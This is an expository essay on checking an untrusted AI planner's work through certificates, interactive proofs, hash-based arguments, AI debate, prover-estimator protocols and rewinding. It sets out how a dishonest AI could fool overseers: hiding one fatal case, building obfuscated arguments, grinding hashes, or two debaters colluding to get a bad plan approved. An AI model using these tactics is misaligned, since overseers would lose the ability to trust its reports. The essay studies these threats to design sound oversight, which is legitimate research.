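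Certificates for negative answers are already standard in the neighbouring field of SAT solving, where programs determine whether logical formulas can be satisfied. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) reports that the main track of the SAT competition has required them for about a decade. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers for solvers so that nobody has to trust the solvers themselves.

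A certificate may convince a manager without explaining anything. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) notes that such proofs are not enough to help people understand why no plan exists. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) offers a possible remedy. An AI would put a plan into words, a program would reconstruct the plan from those words, and the manager would receive the explanation only if the reconstructed plan matched the original. The paper suggests that faithful explanations could also make certificates intelligible.

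### Checking a document with dice

A manager with dice can check some documents without redoing the work behind them. Suppose one table lists how many patients of each type will be on each ward, and another lists how many doses of each drug a patient of each type needs. Multiplying the tables gives the doses needed on each ward:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ward 1: 1 surgical patient, 2 medical patients | 19 | 22 |
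| Ward 2: 3 surgical patients, 4 medical patients | 43 | 50 |

A surgical patient needs 5 doses of drug A and 6 of drug B, and a medical patient needs 7 and 8. To check the planner's totals, the manager invents a random price per dose for each drug, say 2 for A and 5 for B. A surgical patient then costs 40 and a medical patient 54, so ward 2, with 3 surgical and 4 medical patients, should cost 3 × 40 + 4 × 54 = 336. The planner's totals of 43 doses of A and 50 of B give 43 × 2 + 50 × 5 = 336, which agrees. If the planner had written 51 instead of 50, the result would have been 341.

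Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced this check in 1977. If the manager draws each price at random from 0 to 96, a wrong table passes with probability at most 1/97. For tables with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

The planner doesn't need to be present, but it must hand over its table before the manager draws the prices. A planner that knew the prices would be 2 and 5 could report 48 doses of each drug for ward 2, and the total cost would still be 336 even though both numbers are wrong.

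Freivalds' manager still reads the whole table. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* let the verifier read only a few places, chosen at random. In an ordinary timetable, this would probably miss a single clash among 10,000 lines. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved in 1992, shows that the planner can rewrite a certificate for any NP claim so that errors are easy to find. The new document is longer, but still of polynomial length, and the verifier reads a fixed number of bits however long it is. A correct document always passes, and any document for a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most about one in a million.

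In symbols, the theorem is NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)], which means that the verifier uses O(log n) random bits and reads O(1) bits of the written proof. The proof of the theorem uses polynomials much as sumcheck does, so that a false claim leads to inconsistencies throughout the document. The theorem makes checking faster but doesn't extend it to new claims, since short documents of this kind still cover only NP.

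### Documents too long to print

A verifier can check more if the document is much longer. In the small plan with three uncertainties, the planner could write a table of its replies to every possible sequence of random numbers. The table would contain one first message, 97 second messages and 9,409 third messages. The manager then draws three numbers and looks up three entries. A false claim still passes with probability at most 3/97, because a cheating planner could also answer from a fixed table in conversation.

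For the plan with forty mishaps and the prime 2^61 − 1, the number of entries would have more than 700 digits. Nobody could write such a document, but it is useful in theory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that a verifier who can look up any entry in an exponentially long document can check exactly the problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates of exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

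NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is probably larger, so in theory a fixed document is at least as powerful as a conversation with one planner. In one of the hardest problems in NEXP, two teams cannot talk to each other during the move, and each sees only part of what happens. The manager wants to know whether any joint playbook would give them a good enough chance of success.

A document can be more powerful than a planner because each entry stays the same whatever else the manager looks up, so the manager can compare entries and catch contradictions. A planner in conversation can adapt each reply to all the questions so far. If the planner produces the document's entries on request, it can adapt those too, and PSPACE is again the limit.

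If the planner can compute the document, a cryptographic method can replace the printed copy. The planner first publishes a short fingerprint of the whole document, then reveals only the entries the manager chooses, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Joe Kilian used this method in 1992. It works only if the planner cannot find two documents with the same fingerprint.

### Replacing the dice with a hash

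An interactive proof convinces only someone who knows that the numbers were random. If the manager shows the hospital's board a transcript, the board cannot tell whether the planner knew the numbers in advance. In the sumcheck example, a transcript with 0 as the first random number could pass every check even though the claim of 2 failures is false.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to replace the manager's random numbers with the output of a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The planner writes its first message, hashes it together with the claim, and uses the result as the first random number. It does the same after each later message and publishes everything as one document. Any reader can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks.

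The disadvantage is that a cheating planner can now try out lies in private. In conversation, a planner that claims 2 failures has one attempt, with a success rate of at most 3.1%. With the hash, it can test all 97 first messages that pass the manager's first check. If the hash numbers behave like random numbers, there is about a 63% chance that at least one works. If none does, the planner can try thousands of combinations of first and second messages and is almost certain to succeed.

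The numbers therefore have to be much larger in a written certificate than in a conversation. For the plan with forty mishaps, the prime 2^61 − 1 gave the manager an excellent guarantee in conversation. But with a hash, a cheating planner would need around 2 × 10^17 attempts to fool the reader, which a large data centre could make.

A planner with unlimited computing power could cheat however large the numbers were, so cryptographers call such a document an *argument* rather than a proof. A better hash function cannot remove this limitation, assuming that NP and PSPACE differ. If no false claim had a document that passed, these documents would be short certificates for everything in PSPACE, so NP and PSPACE would be equal.

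Even against a planner with limited computing power, soundness depends on the hash function. Security proofs often treat it as an oracle that gives random answers. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that such proofs can be misleading. In their simplest example, a program receives a message m, sends it to the oracle, and reveals a secret if the answer is f(m), where f is a particular hash function. A random oracle almost never gives that answer, but if the designers use f as the oracle, it always does. Canetti and colleagues also constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. They called these schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had the same flaw.

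In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a similar problem in a much more ordinary system, a popular argument based on the GKR protocol, which uses sumcheck to check a computation layer by layer. The verifier tests a program's output at a random point determined by a hash. They wrote a program that computes the same hash to learn the point in advance, then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point. So the verifier accepts a false statement. The attack works for any hash function.

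They also showed that for any program and any output, they could write another program that behaves identically and comes with an accepted proof that it produces that output, whether or not it does. The guarantee therefore has to depend on how someone wrote the program, not only on what it does.

Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the attack exciting in theory but expects no practical break, because the examples are still highly contrived. This is less reassuring for plan review, where the planner may write both the model of the building and the proof, and could put the contrived part in the model. The manager can make that harder by having someone else write the model first. Khovratovich and colleagues also found attacks in which the program does not depend on the hash function, but those are less practical or need further assumptions.

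### One document, many readers

Any number of people can check an ordinary certificate, and it does not need a hash. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same file, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

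*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors. One independent checker went through the full proof in less than half an hour. But *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) noted that the proof was too long for anyone to read and that nobody had yet understood it. A document can therefore be far too long for a manager to read even when it is short enough for a program the manager trusts to check.

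Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. Few hospital plans come with a vetted formal statement. *RPX* (2026) certifies relations between mathematical models written by AI agents, but someone still has to check separately that a model matches the original request.

Many certificates also remain useful after the manager has signed. A nurse can compare the timetable with what happens on Saturday morning. If the porters find that the generator cannot be disconnected from the old building, they know at once which part of the model was wrong. A sumcheck transcript can't be used this way, because a message like 5(7 − 6X) doesn't correspond to anything in the hospital.

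### What a readable document cannot settle

The claim that no combination of forty mishaps makes the plan fail is a coNP claim, and it may have no short certificate that a reviewer can trust regardless of who wrote it. Letting the reviewer run random checks after reading the certificate, as in Freivalds' check, probably doesn't help enough. That procedure is an interactive proof with a single message, and a fixed number of messages is probably not enough for every coNP claim. The same obstacle applies to exact counts of failures and to claims that every later event has a good response.

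The manager needs a certificate only for the plan they are about to sign, not for every true claim, and they can send back any plan that comes without one. The planner can then design plans that are easy to certify, for instance by hiring a second generator so that a short argument covers every ventilator. This is probably the best reason to ask for a document first, although the extra generator costs money and requiring a certificate may rule out some good plans.

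It doesn't help with facts the planner cannot change, such as exactly how many of the 1.1 trillion combinations would cut the power in the old building as it stands. If that count has no short certificate, the manager can either question the planner or accept a hash-based document and assume the planner cannot forge it.

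## The case for two competing AIs

Both options need an explicit formula for failure. A condition such as "the lift fails and the generator is late" is easy to turn into arithmetic, but much of what matters in a hospital move is not. A senior nurse can say whether it is acceptable to leave a confused patient in a corridor for twenty minutes, even without being able to state the rule behind the answer. The theory treats the nurse's judgement as an oracle.

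Sumcheck then fails at its last step, because no nurse can say whether the plan is acceptable when "the east lift has failed" has the value 5. In *debate*, two AIs defend opposing answers before a weaker judge. Its supporters argue that every procedure with a single planner has this problem, and that a second AI solves it.

### One bad case in ten thousand

Suppose the plan could lead to 10,000 situations that call for the nurse's judgement, and the planner claims that the nurse would approve of them all. If the nurse would reject just one, the claim is false, but a manager who has time to ask about only 50, chosen at random, has a 0.5% chance of finding it.

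Questioning the planner doesn't help. A cheating planner can behave exactly as an honest one would if the nurse approved of everything. The manager then has the same conversation with either planner, unless one of the questions to the nurse is about the bad situation. A sound procedure has to accept the true claim with probability at least 2/3 and the false one with probability at most 1/3. So the manager must ask the nurse about each of the 10,000 situations with probability at least 1/3, which means more than 3,300 questions on average. For 1.1 trillion combinations of mishaps, it means more than 360 billion.

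The cheating planner needs no special computing power, since it only has to pretend that one "no" is a "yes". If the answers came from a formula, sumcheck would make one bad case visible almost everywhere, but a single "no" from the nurse doesn't change the other 9,999 answers.

### Proofs that fail with an oracle

A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties may consult the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, built an oracle with which it fails, even for some coNP claims. The claim about the nurse is a coNP claim, because one "no" refutes it. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the two then conjectured that some coNP claims have no interactive proof even without an oracle, a conjecture he helped to refute in 1989. *The Role of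 Relativization in Complexity Theory* attributes the difference an oracle makes to the algebra, and shows that IP = PSPACE still holds if the oracle also answers questions about points that are not real cases.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that almost every oracle has the same effect as the 1988 oracle, which was built for the purpose. If all of an oracle's answers are chosen by coin toss, then with probability 1 some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Istrate (2026) proved a stronger result in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*. With such an oracle, there is a coNP problem for which any interactive proof that accepts only true claims covers just finitely many of them.

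Adding a second planner that cooperates with the first does not solve the problem, even if the manager keeps the two apart. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* that proofs from isolated, cooperating planners also fail with the 1988 oracle. But the paper shows that such planners can still prove the results of quantum computations with any oracle.

The hash-based documents of the last section don't help either. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that if a computation of t steps consults a random oracle, no general method lets a verifier check it with substantially fewer than t questions to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and a cheating prover has limited resources.

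These theorems rule out only procedures that would work whatever the nurse's answers were. A real nurse's answers are not random. A nurse who objects to one patient waiting in a corridor will probably object to similar cases, and a procedure might exploit such patterns. Fortnow warns against inferring anything about the ordinary world from random oracles, but that warning has less force here because the nurse's judgement really is part of the problem.

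In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute turned the theorems into a rule of thumb, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026): "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The rule does not apply when a program can do the checking, as with a mathematical proof. Someone may also find an application that breaks it, which would be welcome because methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. *How to Avoid Debate* itself gets round the barrier with a single planner, under extra conditions. A result that does relativise may still be useless in practice, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not the limits of the AI's abilities.

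### An opponent who points to the bad case

A competing AI lets the manager settle the claim about 10,000 situations by asking one question. The planner says that the nurse would approve of them all, the opponent names situation 7,312, and the manager asks the nurse about that one. If the nurse objects, the claim is false; otherwise, the opponent has lost.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018 and showed that it can decide any problem in PSPACE. Their argument is much simpler than Shamir's. For example, a planner might claim that a month-long plan has a good response to every event. In a debate, the opponent chooses each event (the "for every" moves) and the planner chooses each response (the "for some" moves). After 30 days they have played out one of the 2^60 possible histories, and the manager asks the nurse whether it ended acceptably.

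If the claim is true, the planner has a good response to whatever the opponent chooses, and if it is false, the opponent can always choose an event that keeps the planner on course to lose. The argument works with any oracle because it uses no randomness or polynomials and the final question is about a situation that could really happen. Two competing AIs can therefore establish what one planner could prove when the failure condition had a formula, even when it has none.

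Beth Barnes and Christiano extended the method in 2020 with *cross-examination*. One AI can ask the other several questions, and the other answers each without seeing its answers to the rest. In practice, this could be done by *rewinding* the AI to an earlier saved state between questions. Suppose the planner claims that two teams who cannot talk to each other have a good joint playbook. It says what the east team does after a lift failure, then is rewound and says what the west team does. It cannot adjust one team's action to suit the other's, so its answers work like entries in a printed document. With an opponent choosing the questions, the manager can check anything in NEXP, as with the exponentially long documents in the last section.

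### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 30-day game, choosing even the first event well may require working out how the other 59 moves would go, which no real AI could do in general. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore examines what debate can achieve if the honest side has only polynomial time.

The idea is easiest to see as a halving game. Suppose a thorough review of the plan would take a million small steps, some of them questions to the nurse, and the planner claims that it would end in approval:

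1. The planner states what the reviewer's notes would contain halfway through.
2. The opponent, which has worked through the same review, says which half contains a mistake.
3. They split that half in the same way, and continue until one step is left.
4. The manager checks that step, with at most one question to the nurse.

If the planner's conclusion is wrong, the opponent can always choose a half that contains a mistake. This is the first half if the notes at the midpoint are wrong, and the second half if they are right. The game lasts only 20 rounds. An honest AI does little more work than the review would take, and it wins even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power.

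Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the review is. They extended the result to people who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean. The two AIs still need to know what the nurse would say at each step, but they are supposed to predict this from their training, so only the manager's questions take up the nurse's time. After training, the designers would ask no human and would trust the planner's output unless the opponent found a flaw.

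The main restriction is that the planner must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time. This suits an AI that proposes a plan in ordinary language and argues at length that it will work. It rules out a claim about 1.1 trillion combinations of mishaps unless the planner has an argument much shorter than a case-by-case review.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It uses "cross-examination" for a simpler technique, in which one AI writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. For a circuit with about a million (2^20) logic gates, the planner writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names one that is wrong. The judge reads that gate's 20-bit number, the planner's value for it and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits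 in all.

The same method applies to the judge's own reasoning. If a judge would have to run a long program on the transcript to decide who won, the planner can write out that program's steps and the opponent can point to a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every problem a debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The result limits how much the manager must read, but the manager must still judge that part correctly, and a question about a confused patient is much harder to check than a bit in a transcript.

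### Two AIs that may not compete

An interactive proof protects the manager from any planner, but debate does so only if one of the two AIs argues honestly and well. If both AIs aim to get a bad plan approved, the opponent raises no objection and the manager approves it. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs both AIs to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to be truthful, which may not be realistic.

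Supporters of debate reply that training can give an AI the incentive to point out real flaws in its opponent's case, because the two AIs play a game in which one wins exactly when the other loses. Chen and colleagues note that the 2018 proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Doubly-efficient debate partly answers the point about equal abilities, since its honest side can beat a far more powerful liar, but it doesn't address the problem of two AIs that have learned to cooperate.

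Training adds another problem, because the AIs have to learn what persuades the judge. Most theoretical work assumes the judge is known, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. When they modelled this learning, they found problems that competing debaters could never learn but cooperating ones could learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that, for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts lead to at least on the order of d × k mistakes. This matters because debate relies on human verdicts, although experiments have given some evidence that it helps weak judges.

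Debate is also poorly suited to confidential information such as patient records. If both AIs have the records, a dishonest one can show them to the manager. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that even if only the honest AI has the confidential data, no debate protocol can keep it hidden for every computation that uses a random oracle.

### Flaws that neither side can find

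The objection that has most shaped recent work on debate is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest AI can break a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is false, but nobody can tell which. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

The standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The planner claims that the number is prime. A well-known test quickly shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. The planner divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

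The opponent has to say which of the ten ranges contains the factor, and can only guess. If it guesses right, the planner divides that range into ten again. To reach the false claim at the bottom, the opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row. It therefore loses, even though it is as capable as the planner and knows that the planner is lying. The PSPACE theorem does not reveal this problem because it assumes an all-powerful opponent, which could find the factor. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring an argument short enough to write out in full, but this rules out many of the claims that made debate attractive.

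Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different solution. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It becomes an *estimator*, which says how likely each part is to be true:

1. The planner breaks its claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each part.
3. The planner picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
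4. They repeat the process with that part, until a human judges the last one.

The planner gains only if it is right about the direction of an error, and its gain is proportional to the error's size. With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The planner doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it divides that claim in the same way, the next error is at most about 0.01. The planner therefore no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

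Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any planner strategy, some estimator does well against it on average while using not much more computing power than the planner. They construct this estimator by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities until the planner can no longer distinguish them from the truth. The required computing power grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is about 11 billion for ten parts, so the method is practical only for very small q.

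### The price of stability

An honest planner can also lose if the estimator gives slightly low probabilities to many true parts, because a conclusion that needs all of them then looks unlikely. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026 because the original version had led to an error in their main theorem.

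Suppose 99 earlier hospital moves are relevant to the safety of a ventilator procedure, and the planner reports how many of them went well. The table shows how easily a few false reports could reverse the planner's conclusion.

| Planner's report | Conclusion holds if | False reports needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check of a favourable report finds a false one | Smallest ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
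| 66 went well | most went well | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 went well | most went well | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 99 went well | all went well | 1 | 1% | 99 |

By this measure, the claim that the nurse would approve of all 10,000 situations has a ρ of 10,000. So the main reply to the obfuscation problem performs worst on the kind of claim that showed the need for an opponent. Repeatedly halving a long review doesn't help either. Each level needs both halves to be right, so ρ is 2, and over 20 levels the work multiplies to 2^20, about the same as the million steps of the original review.

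Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements. This is reasonable for a claim about medical evidence but less reassuring for safety claims, which often require every part to hold, since a single ventilator without power can kill a patient. The protocol does err on the safe side, because it rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. A planner can sometimes respond by adding backups, so that no single misjudgement is fatal.

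### How many judgements a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol and removed some of its weaknesses. The planner breaks its claim into parts and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, the planner loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most, and the process repeats. After d levels, a human judges the part that is left.

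If the planner's claim is false, each of the d levels leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a single debate catches the planner with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Running 293 debates, with one human judgement per debate, raises that probability to about 99%.

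The guarantee now holds for every question, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. Following the rules honestly is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol the estimator's winning strategy depended on the planner's. An honest planner must still be able to answer every part it might have to defend.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for such a tree of claims if human judgement is a black box, because roughly ρ^d questions to the oracle are necessary. This bound counts the opponent's questions as well as the manager's, so it is consistent with the debate in which the manager asked the nurse just once. The opponent that named situation 7,312 had already predicted the nurse's answer correctly. An AI that predicts the nurse well can search through 10,000 predictions and give the manager a single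 question to ask, but it cannot search through every combination in a very large plan.

Doing better would require using more information about human judgement than the answers people give. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a person's judgement, as IP = PSPACE would require, though a weaker assumption might be enough.

The opponent in the protocol measures how sensitive the argument is and then makes a weighted random choice, so it doesn't need to know which of the planner's answers are false. For simple rules such as a majority vote, a program that the manager trusts could probably do both steps, and the manager would then need only one AI.

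## The case for a single planner under extra conditions

A second AI protects the manager only if it argues against the first. Two groups of researchers have looked for ways to use a single planner without having to trust it. Chen and colleagues found that this is possible if a few wrong answers from the nurse cannot change the review's result. Later in 2026, a group with two of the same members showed that checking takes less work if the manager can also return the planner to an earlier saved state.

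### Reviews that tolerate a few wrong answers

Suppose a thorough review of the hospital plan would ask the nurse 10,000 questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. The review is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. With ε = 1%, any 100 answers can be wrong without changing the result. In some reviews, a wrong answer also changes which questions come later. A later answer then counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

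If the true result is rejection, a planner that claims approval needs more than 100 wrong answers to support the claim. Random checks easily find errors this common. The impossibility theorems about single planners don't rule out this approach, because they rely on computations whose result can depend on a single answer.

When the review fixes all its questions in advance, the protocol of Chen and colleagues goes like this:

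1. The planner carries out the whole review and keeps a list of the 10,000 questions and answers.
2. In a series of random challenges, the planner argues that the listed answers lead to approval. The technique, an *interactive proof of proximity*, lets the manager read only a few entries of the list, and only at the end.
3. The planner reveals those entries, and the manager puts the same questions to the nurse. If any answer differs, the manager rejects.
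4. The planner proves that these are the questions the review would really have asked. Otherwise it could replace a hard question with an easy one.

Reviews in stages need an extra precaution. For example, the nurse might first say which patients can share an ambulance. A program would then work out the ambulance loads, and the nurse would judge each load. Because the review tolerates some errors, many slightly different lists of first-stage answers are close enough to the truth to pass, and they lead to different loads. A dishonest planner could wait to see which loads the manager wants to check, then choose the first-stage list that makes those loads look good.

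To prevent this, the planner has to send a *checksum* of each stage's list at the start. Suppose a stage has four yes-or-no answers, the truth is 1, 0, 1, 1, and the planner can get away with one error. It might use 0, 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0, 1. The sum of the answers, and the sum after multiplying each answer by its position, are enough to tell these lists apart. They are 2 and 7 for the first list, and 2 and 5 for the second. No two lists within one error of the truth have the same pair of numbers. The manager doesn't know the truth, so they can't work out which list the planner chose, but the planner can no longer switch lists. A checksum that tolerates 100 errors needs at least 200 numbers.

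Chen and colleagues also give a cryptographic version. The planner publishes a short fingerprint of its list and proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. It then reveals 2/ε entries that the manager picks at random. This takes a fixed number of rounds and, unlike in the other versions, the manager's computing time does not grow in proportion to the length of the review. But the guarantee holds only against planners with limited computing power.

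The table shows how many questions the manager must ask the oracle. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false result is at most 2^-σ. Here d is the number of stages, and Õ omits logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Questions to the oracle | Which planners it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust review, all questions fixed in advance | O(σ/ε) | Any |
| Robust review with d stages | Õ(σd/ε) | Any |
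| Robust review with a fingerprint | O(1/ε), for an error of at most 1/2 | Those with limited computing power |
| Oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those with limited computing power |

For a robust review, none of these counts depends directly on the number of questions in the full review. If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 299 random checks miss every error less than 5% of the time (0.99^299 is about 0.0495), whether the review has 10,000 questions or 10 million. The planner still has to supply all the answers, presumably by predicting what the nurse would say.

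If one wrong answer among 10,000 can change the result, a manager who checks answers at random needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many checks as going through every answer once. A manager who avoids repeats still has to check about 9,500 of the 10,000 answers.

### Plans that one step can ruin

Chen and colleagues defend robustness on the grounds that people make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change is not very meaningful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability in debate in much the same way.

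The argument has some force. Suppose the nurse gives a wrong answer once in a thousand questions, and the plan passes only if the nurse approves all 10,000 situations. The nurse would mistakenly object to even a perfect plan about ten times, so it would almost certainly fail, and the manager would learn very little from the review.

But this is a reason to improve the review. One fatal step is just as dangerous when the nurse is unreliable, and the manager still needs to find it. The main example in *How to Avoid Debate*, a long legal contract, has the same difficulty because one incorrect passage makes the whole contract unacceptable.

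The natural reply is redundancy. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, and they leave a theory of this as an open problem. Redundancy works well against honest mistakes. If three nurses each make independent errors on one question in a thousand, their majority is wrong on about three in a million, so all 10,000 verdicts are right about 97% of the time. Nurses who trained together may share blind spots, which would make the improvement smaller.

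However, redundancy does not make a lie easier to find. If all three nurses would object to one situation, the planner now has to misreport two of their answers about it, out of 30,000 answers in total. The share of false answers falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000, and the number of random draws needed to find one with 95% confidence rises from about 30,000 to about 45,000. With more nurses per question, the share approaches 1 in 20,000. Adding a backup generator has a similar effect if the planner can hide the problem by lying about both generators.

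A claim is robust only if the number of lies needed to change the conclusion grows with the size of the review. Claims about totals and averages can have this property. For example, whether the move finishes by Sunday night may depend on thousands of small judgements, none of which matters much alone. The claim that every ventilator keeps its power does not have this property. For claims like this, an honest opponent that points to the bad case is far more useful than random checks.

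The manager may also find it hard to tell whether a review is robust, because this can depend on the true answers. In the example of 99 earlier hospital moves, if 49 really went well, a single false report creates a majority. The manager can demand a margin by requiring the planner to list at least 60 successes, so that a false majority takes at least 11 lies. More complicated reviews may have no such simple margin, and Chen and colleagues say that researchers still need to learn which realistic tasks are robust.

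### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The other condition that Chen and colleagues study is that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The manager can then check the whole list with a single question, even when one answer decides everything.

For example, the lift company's secret simulator might take a number and return its square modulo 97. The manager knows only that the formula has degree at most 2. Suppose the review includes two questions for the simulator, first 3 and then 5, whose true answers are 9 and 25. The planner describes the questions by the line G(X) = 2X + 1, which gives 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2, and the answers by F(X) = 4X² + 4X + 1, which gives 9 and 25 at the same points. If the planner is honest, F(X) equals the simulator's answer to G(X) for every X, including values that match no question in the review.

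A planner that wants to report 26 instead of 25 could use 4X² + 5X, which gives 9 and 26. It must cryptographically commit to its polynomials before the manager draws a random X. If the manager draws 10, the line gives 21, and the simulator returns 441, or 53 modulo 97. The planner's polynomial gives 450, or 62 modulo 97, so the manager rejects. As in sumcheck, the true and false polynomials can agree at only a few points, here at most two, so a false answer passes with probability at most 2/97.

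The nurse cannot take part here either, because the manager's single question is about a point that probably corresponds to no real situation.

A database is a better fit, because a standard construction extends any table of entries to a low-degree polynomial. A manager could use this polynomial to check a claim that none of 10,000 patient records mentions a particular allergy, even if only one record contradicted the claim. Evaluating the polynomial at a random point generally requires combining every entry in the table, but a trusted database operator would have to do this only once. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

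### Restoring the planner to a saved state

Cross-examination in debate already relies on rewinding, which restores an AI to an earlier saved state between questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to question a single planner, in procedures called *rewindable interactive proofs*.

Suppose the planner claims that 41 patients fit into 40 ambulance places, one patient to a place. The manager picks two patients at random and asks where each will go. A planner that remembers its first answer can always give a different place the second time. If the manager restores the planner to the same saved state before each question, each answer can depend only on that state and the question. The planner then answers as if it had written a complete list of places in advance. Any such list gives at least two patients the same place,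 so the manager finds a clash with probability at least 1/820.

Under the 2020 cross-examination rules in Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Writeup*, a debater can rewind its opponent, ask it the same question about ten times, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. The rules were originally meant to stop dishonest debaters from changing what they had meant by a vague phrase. In a rewindable proof, the manager asks the questions, and no opponent is needed.

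Rewinding lets the manager treat the planner as an enormous fixed document without storing it or using a hash. Guan and colleagues prove that one rewindable planner can replace any number of isolated provers without increasing the error. When there is no oracle, isolated provers can establish anything in NEXP, so a single rewindable planner can too and is no longer limited to PSPACE.

Two isolated provers can also replace a rewindable planner, but the standard method gives a much weaker guarantee of catching a false claim. One prover answers all the questions, and the other answers just one of them, chosen at random, to check that their answers match. If a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and catches a false claim with probability at least 2/3, the two-prover version is guaranteed to catch it with a probability of only 1/150.

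### Checking a robust review by rewinding

A 1 in 820 chance of finding a clash is too small to be much use. Guan and colleagues therefore have the planner encode its record of the review with an *error-correcting code*, which lengthens texts so that the encoded versions of any two different texts differ in many places. The manager reads entries from the encoded record by restoring the planner to the moment it fixed the record and asking for one entry at a time, so the planner never sends the whole encoded record.

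The planner first proves that its record is valid and leads to the claimed result. The manager then picks some of the nurse's questions at random, recovers the planner's recorded answers from the encoded text, and asks the nurse the same questions. As in the earlier protocol, a false result needs so many wrong answers that the manager will probably find one.

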